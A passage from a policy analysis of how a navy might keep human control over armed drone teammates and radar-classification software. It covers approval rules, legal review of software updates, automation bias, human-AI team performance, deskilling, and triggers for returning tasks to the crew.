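| Power to refuse | One action stops the attack, and no answer counts as a refusal | Cut the link or distract the operator |
| Record | What the screen showed, who answered, when, and the software version | Ask investigators to reconstruct an attack from the record |

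These requirements determine much about the hardware, though none of them specifies an algorithm. The time to decide has to start when the evidence reaches the operator. A 5-megabyte image takes 4 seconds to arrive over a 10-megabit-per-second link, so an operator given 20 seconds from the drone's request would have only 16 to decide.

How the system treats an operator's silence determines whether a person or the machine is in charge when the operator is busy. If silence counts as refusal, a person must approve every attack, but if it counts as consent, the machine attacks unless somebody objects. A programmer could switch from one to the other with a few lines of code, so the navy should put the rule in the requirement and make any change to it subject to legal review.

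Refusing should also be as easy as approving. If an operator can approve with one click but has to justify each refusal to a superior, many will approve doubtful cases. The navy could ask for a reason for both decisions or for neither.

When a commander approves an area in advance, the same features apply at the time of approval. The commander may have an hour to decide, but the information will age during the flight. An image taken two hours before an attack would not show a bus that arrived since. The permission should therefore expire, and the drone should be able to report a change that calls the permission into question. The record has to include the limits as well as the result.

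### When an update reopens the legal review

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. France and Britain are bound by it. The United States is not a party to the treaty but conducts legal reviews under its own policy. The review covers the weapon's normal or expected use, and commanders must still judge whether each attack is lawful.

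Software may behave differently after its review, whereas a conventional missile changes little. Suppose a drone teammate's first program mistakes one vehicle in 1,000 for a launcher, with the errors spread evenly across vehicle types, and an update cuts the rate to one in 2,000. On a test set of 10,000 vehicles, including 100 ambulances, the old program makes 10 mistakes, of which an average of 0.1 involve ambulances. The new program makes five, but four of them involve ambulances. The update has halved the overall error rate but made the drone 40 times as likely to mistake an ambulance, which the law specially protects, for a launcher.

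The lawyers would miss this if they saw only the average, so they need separate results for protected people and vehicles, and for each place where the navy plans to use the drone. The ethics committee's January 2025 opinion supports this approach by tying approval to clearly defined uses and calling for the checks to be reviewed as systems and their applications change. Under the 2021 opinion, commanders may change a drone's mission, but changes to the conditions in which it may operate should go through a controlled technical and operational process.

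The navy could sort updates by their effect on the weapon's use:

| Change | Example | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on critical functions | A clearer fuel display | Automated tests and a record of the version |
| Same task, different behaviour | A newly trained program for recognising launchers | Repeat the tests on protected people and vehicles, then have a lawyer compare them with the original review |
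| New task, target or place | Attacks in a town instead of on an empty coast | A new legal review, with new limits and training |
| Learning during a mission | The program changes after each contact | Forbid it, or review in advance what it may change |

This sorting also makes the workload manageable. If a full review takes four months and the supplier sends an update every month, reviewing every update would take 48 months of work a year, enough for four teams. If only two updates a year need a full review, one team can do both in eight months. Suppliers and officials may call a change minor to avoid delay, so the lawyers should be able to reclassify an update themselves.

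A navy that can swap software between suppliers also needs records of which program was running at any given time. Without them, an investigator could not tell whether an unlawful attack resulted from a bad order, a misleading display or a recent software update.

### Approval by habit

Pribetich warns that human control may become "essentially theoretical" when the machine has already prepared the decision and the person merely confirms it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both people aboard. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. A person authorised the shot, but the British inquiry found that the battery lacked its full communications equipment, which might have given the Patriot crew a better picture of nearby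 aircraft.

People can also stop checking even when they are under no time pressure. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events, compared with 59% for students whose usually reliable aid failed to point those events out. Students are not trained air-defence crews, and the task was artificial, but a difference this large is a reason not to treat an approval button as proof of human control.

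Supporters of human approval reply that the navy can measure the habit and train against it. It can include false targets in exercises and record how many each operator refuses. Operators can give their own opinion before they see the software's, which takes longer but stops them from simply agreeing. If a crew still fails to spot false targets, the navy should stop counting the crew's approval as a safeguard and restrict what the drone may attack. These measures are sensible, but they need to continue for as long as the weapon is in service, because operators will relax as the software improves.

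### Approval that comes too late

Requiring approval can also make a weapon too slow. Suppose the teammates find six launchers at once, each ready to fire in two minutes, and an operator needs 30 seconds to check each one. One operator can check only four in time. Two operators can check all six in 90 seconds, so a navy can keep human approval for this mission if it adds a second operator to each watch. With three watches, that means paying for three more berths.

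More operators would not help against a very fast missile, so the usual solution is for a person to decide beforehand when the ship may defend itself automatically. Under the American directive, some supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases do not need senior review, and Britain's hypersonic example rests on similar reasoning. Missiles approaching a warship in open sea are also easier to tell from civilians than vehicles on a road are, so permission to defend the ship automatically carries less legal risk than permission to attack targets ashore.

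Advance approval becomes a formality if the limits are too wide. Suppose a teammate's software mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher. If it examines 50 lorries on an empty coast, there is about a 5% chance that it will attack one by mistake. If it examines 5,000 in a town, it will attack five on average. Commanders should therefore set limits according to who and what is likely to be inside the area, as well as its size. The French committee's rule requires commanders to approve new limits however urgent the situation. The navy will sometimes miss a target as a result, and there is no technical solution when the link is down.

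Some officers will object that an enemy may not accept such a delay. The committee expected this in 2021 and recommended research into defending against SALA without using them. France can also make its own restraint harder to abandon in a crisis by building a physical lock into each armed teammate, so that it cannot release a weapon without a person's signal. This would partly answer Pribetich's worry about weapons that a quick software change could turn into SALA. The lock would also let an enemy disarm the teammates by jamming that signal, so the navy would need crewed Rafales for the targets it had to hit.

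## How should roles change when machines do better or worse than expected?

A rule that reserves a decision for people can last as long as the ship, but most roles aboard depend on estimates of what machines can do, and those estimates go out of date. In 2019 the Ministère des Armées wrote that AI performed poorly in unfamiliar surroundings and sometimes made gross errors, so people mostly used it for simple or less critical tasks. The table compares this and other earlier assumptions with the evidence at the end of 2026.

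| Assumption | Evidence at the end of 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI suits only minor tasks (2019) | Doctors, programmers and armies use it for important ones | Overtaken |
| AI is fragile in unfamiliar surroundings (2019) | Robots still fail most household tasks, and armies publish few error rates | Holds for robots, unknown in combat |
| Units will sometimes have to fight with little AI (2019) | Enemies attack networks and power supplies first | Holds |
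| People and machines together beat either alone (2019) | They usually beat people alone, but not the better of the two | Wrong on average |
| Driverless cars will arrive in steps by about 2032 (2017) | Driverless taxis carry the public in 14 American cities | Partly borne out |
| Naval robots will stay very specialised until 2040 (2026) | Software is more general, but vehicles are less so | Too early to judge |

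### Checking the old assumptions

Much of the progress since 2019 has been in work done at a computer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026 AI overtook human experts on a growing number of clearly defined tasks with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics, software engineering and structured medical diagnosis. The paper still gave people the advantage on new kinds of problems, based largely on tests from 2023 to 2025, but AI's recent mathematical proofs have since shrunk that advantage a great deal. Its point that machines lag at physical work has held up better. It cites a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

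None of this evidence comes from combat, where the enemy hides and deceives and nobody may ever learn the right answer. Delaporte (2026), in *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence*, reports that AI modules in Ukraine's Delta system identify and classify thousands of Russian targets a week despite jamming. A speaker at an Assemblée nationale hearing said AI was very widely used for targeting in the conflict in Iran. Targeting is not a minor task, so the 2019 description of how people use AI is out of date in war too. But neither source gives an error rate, and an army in a hurry may use fragile software because the alternative is worse.

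The 2019 strategy also used a forecast for self-driving cars from the consultancies Gartner and PwC, based on studies from 2017. The forecast put the later steps towards a driverless car 5 to 7, 10 and 15 years away, or between about 2022 and 2032. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that the company's driverless taxis had reached 14 cities by September 2026. They completed 1,528,823 rides in California that month, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The taxis still operate only in chosen cities, so they fall short of the top level of the scale, which is a car that can drive anywhere.

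The forecast was less useful as a guide to how the change would happen. It showed the driver doing a little less at each step, whereas Waymo removed the driver completely, but only in certain places. A navy might likewise get software that can sort every radar contact in the open ocean years before it is much help in a crowded strait.

Corman and Lavernhe made their prediction about specialised naval robots in May 2026, so it has hardly been tested. They also advise navies to buy specialised machines, so the prediction could come true by 2040 just because navies took that advice, whatever the software could do by then. A better test would be a trial in which one drone carried out three very different missions with the same software.

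### Do people improve a strong machine's work?

The Ministère des Armées stated in 2019 that people and machines together would outperform either alone. Corman and Lavernhe use a similar idea from the former chess champion Garry Kasparov, that a weak human with a machine and a better process beats a strong human with a machine and a worse process. Kasparov compares only human-machine teams, not a team with a machine working alone.

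Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, made that comparison across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in standard deviations, which puts results from different tasks on one scale. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Working together improved performance by 0.46 when people were better at the task than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better.

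One group of experiments they cite used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine, while people who are bad at it do not.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Only 171 of the results included the AI working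 alone, so the shortfall is less certain than the gain.

The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task. This is only an association, because those experiments may have differed in other ways, but it fits some of the medical evidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a trial in which GPT-4, now an old model, scored 92% on diagnostic cases by itself. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, and doctors without it 74%. In a Swedish mammography trial of about 106,000 women, by contrast, AI took over some of the work and advised the people who did the rest. This raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%.

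Even specialists can struggle to use good advice. In research described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, an AI working alone did better than about three quarters of radiologists. Showing radiologists the AI's assessments moved their answers closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average.

People may use such advice better if they later find out who was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) found that only ten of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When participants got both the answer and an explanation from the AI, the combination tended to beat the better partner by 0.3, although this estimate is very uncertain. With explanations but no answers, it fell short by 0.31. No experiment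 had deliberately varied whether participants learned the answer, so the cause of the difference is unclear. A navy could easily test this in peacetime, when a radar contact's identity often becomes known later, but in war the crew may never find out.

When law or policy reserves a decision for people, the relevant comparison is between people using AI and people working alone, and AI usually helps. For other tasks, planners need to find out whether having a person check the machine makes the result worse.

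### Moving radar contacts from crew to software

The speaker at the Assemblée nationale also asked at what thresholds armed forces should give AI a large role. Planners can set such thresholds in advance, much as they choose signposts in adaptive planning. For each role, they need to write down an assumption, a sign that it has failed, a test, the authority that decides, and a way to reverse a change in the role.

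Suppose, with invented figures, that a carrier in a busy sea detects 240 contacts an hour, and a sailor needs 45 seconds to classify each one as a merchant ship, fishing boat, airliner, warship or something else. Classifying them all would take three hours of work every hour. Four sailors on each watch could manage it with short breaks, so three watches would need 12 sailors. If software classified most of the contacts and referred one in ten to a sailor, who spent a minute on each, the sailor's work would take 24 minutes an hour. One sailor on each watch could do that, so three watches would need three sailors.

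The navy would first run the software unseen while the crew worked normally. It would then test the possible arrangements on 10,000 recorded contacts whose identities it had since confirmed. Vaccaro recommends randomised experiments of this kind in an article from MIT Sloan, comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results might look like this:

| Arrangement | Mistakes | Where they come from |
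|---|---|---|
| Crew alone | 600 | Tired or hurried sailors |
| Software alone | 300 | Mostly unusual contacts |
| Crew checks every answer | 400 | Sailors correct 100 mistakes but overrule 200 correct answers |
| Crew sorts only the 1,000 contacts that the software refers | 220 | Software makes 100 mistakes in the other 9,000, and sailors make 120 |

Sailors who checked every answer would add 100 mistakes. A navy would miss this, and conclude that the sailors were a useful safeguard, if it compared their results only with those of a crew working without the machine. The sailors would do more good if they checked fewer contacts and spent more time on each.

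The last arrangement works only if the software refers the right contacts. Margondai and colleagues report that language models tend to state high confidence whether or not they are right, so the navy should test this separately. It should also set separate limits for different mistakes, since taking a warship for a trawler is much more dangerous than the reverse. If the results held up, the navy could hand over contacts in the open ocean first and write the division of roles like this:

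| Assumption | Sign that it has failed | Test | Who decides | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone makes about 30 mistakes in 1,000 | 40 or more, two months running | 1,000 recent contacts each month | Captain | Software proposes and sailors confirm, nearest contacts first |
| It refers the difficult contacts | More than 20 mistakes in 1,000 among those it kept | A sample of the contacts it kept | Captain | Software refers more of them |
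| Sailors do better than the software on referred contacts | Software does better in two yearly tests | Sailors and software sort the same contacts | Naval staff ashore | Keep the consoles and the training for two more years |
| Sailors can still sort by hand | A watch misidentifies one nearby contact in ten | A monthly exercise without the software | Captain | More practice, and no further handover |

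The third entry covers a machine that does better than expected. Without it, the crew might keep doing a job for years after the software became better at it, because nobody would have a reason to check.

Requiring two bad months in a row limits false alarms. Software that averages 30 mistakes in 1,000 will make 40 or more in about 4% of monthly tests by chance. A captain who reacted to a single bad month would have about a 40% chance of taking the task back needlessly at least once a year. Waiting for a second bad month cuts this to about 2%, but leaves a real fault uncorrected for an extra month. The captain should not have to wait for the test after an obvious failure, such as the software labelling a whole formation of warships as trawlers.

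The captain should be able to take the task back from the software at once. Only the staff ashore should be able to give the software more of the task, after legal review if the change affects the use of weapons. The rules differ because taking the task back unnecessarily means some hard work for the crew, while handing it over too soon could lead to the loss of the ship.

The plan for returning to manual work also has to suit the number of people on watch. If the software failed while 240 contacts were arriving each hour, one sailor sorting 80 an hour by hand would fall behind by 160 an hour. The crew needs a rule about which contacts to ignore, such as distant ones moving away, and has to practise using it.

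### Lost skills and misplaced trust

The best-known evidence that people lose skills when they use AI comes from a study of Polish doctors who look for growths in the bowel. Working without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. Margondai and colleagues give several reasons for doubt, including that the study covered only 19 doctors and that the patients differed between the two periods.

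In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the doctors were no better or worse at the end than at the start. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

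This is reassuring about short periods of use, but most of the doctors used the software for only about 100 examinations, and all of them had already done at least 100 without it. A sailor who joins the navy in 2045 may never have sorted a contact by hand. The Norwegian design would suit a ship because the navy could measure each crew before it received new software, while using it, and with the software off.

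How people use the software may matter as much as whether they have it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who asked AI for help did worse once the researchers removed it. Their later performance was more closely linked to how much they had reasoned for themselves than to how often they had asked for help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback about people's own thinking reduced how much of it they left to an assistant. Asking sailors for their own answer first, a remedy for approval by habit, might therefore also protect their skill, although nobody has shown that this protection would last for years.

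Margondai and colleagues also cite research on airline automation, which found that pilots largely kept their manual skills but got worse at following the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Sailors who only operate the old controls in an exercise would therefore be practising the skills they are least likely to lose. Exercises should also include doubtful contacts, missing data and decisions about what to ignore.

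Skilled people can still trust a machine too much. Sánchez reports that doctors reading images were much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and that wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy. Sailors therefore need practice with software that makes realistic mistakes, not just a lecture on its limits.

### What it costs to fight with little AI

France demands that its units stay able to fight with minimal AI, partly so that they can operate in degraded mode. In 2019 the Ministère des Armées also worried that people who rely on a convenient tool may lose the ability to do without it. Delaporte compares training without AI to the map and compass lessons that soldiers still get in case GPS fails. She points out that communications and electricity, which AI depends on, have been among the first targets in recent wars.

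Under the strategy, autonomous functions should also help when communications fail, so using less AI is not the right response to every failure. The navy has to rely more on a drone's own software if jamming cuts the link to the drone, but less if the enemy has learned to deceive that software. A crew that practises only with everything switched off would be unprepared for either case.

Suppose 80 of the 240 radar contacts an hour are close enough to matter when the software is down. Sorting them would keep one sailor busy without a break, so each watch needs two, and three watches need six. That is half as many as sorting everything by hand would take, but twice as many as the ship needs when the software works. The three extra sailors can do other jobs in normal times, but they still need berths and pay. If all six practise sorting by hand for four hours a week, the training takes 24 sailor-hours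 a week. During practice, the software could keep running with its output hidden and warn them of a dangerous mistake.

The same three sailors could serve as a reserve for several tasks if only one program failed at a time, but a fire or a power cut in the computer room could stop all the programs together. With ten such tasks, the ship would need 30 extra people to keep them all going. The navy probably cannot afford a full reserve for every task, so it has to decide which tasks must continue and accept that the crew will drop the others. It should make that decision before the shipyard fixes the number of berths.

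### Would anyone obey the triggers in a war?

A captain who is short of sailors has a strong reason to keep the software running even after two bad tests. Delaporte reports that critics fear faster operations will push more decisions towards automated systems, and she notes that speed already favours supervision over approval of each action. Officials have also been willing to set safeguards aside in peacetime, as the waivers available for American reviews of autonomous weapons show. A crew might also make the opposite mistake and, after one notorious error, switch off software that still performed much better than they did.

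The navy can make the rules harder to ignore by giving each permission an end date. The software might sort contacts without confirmation for 60 days after a successful test, then go back to proposing identities unless the ship passed another test. The captain could extend the permission, but would have to record a reason and a new date. The permission should never expire automatically during an attack, when a sudden increase in work could be more dangerous than the software's mistakes. A captain could still keep extending the permission for the whole war.

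Agreeing on looser wartime limits beforehand would help. Corman and Lavernhe argue that an autonomous system has to do better than the force would without it, and better than the enemy's system, but does not have to be perfect. In the example, software that had deteriorated to 60 mistakes in 1,000 would fail its peacetime test but still match a full crew. If half the watch were wounded, the captain would be right to keep using it.

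The tests would also become less reliable in war. An enemy can introduce a new decoy within days, and last month's recordings would not contain it. Sailors would probably notice the problem before it showed up in the test results, so the captain needs the authority to act on their reports.

Wartime pressure matters less for the most expensive preparations, because the navy has to make them in peacetime. It must provide the berths and consoles years before the captain needs to take a task back, and keep up the training until then. The greater danger is a budget cut in a quiet year, when the software is working well and the weekly practice looks like a waste of time.
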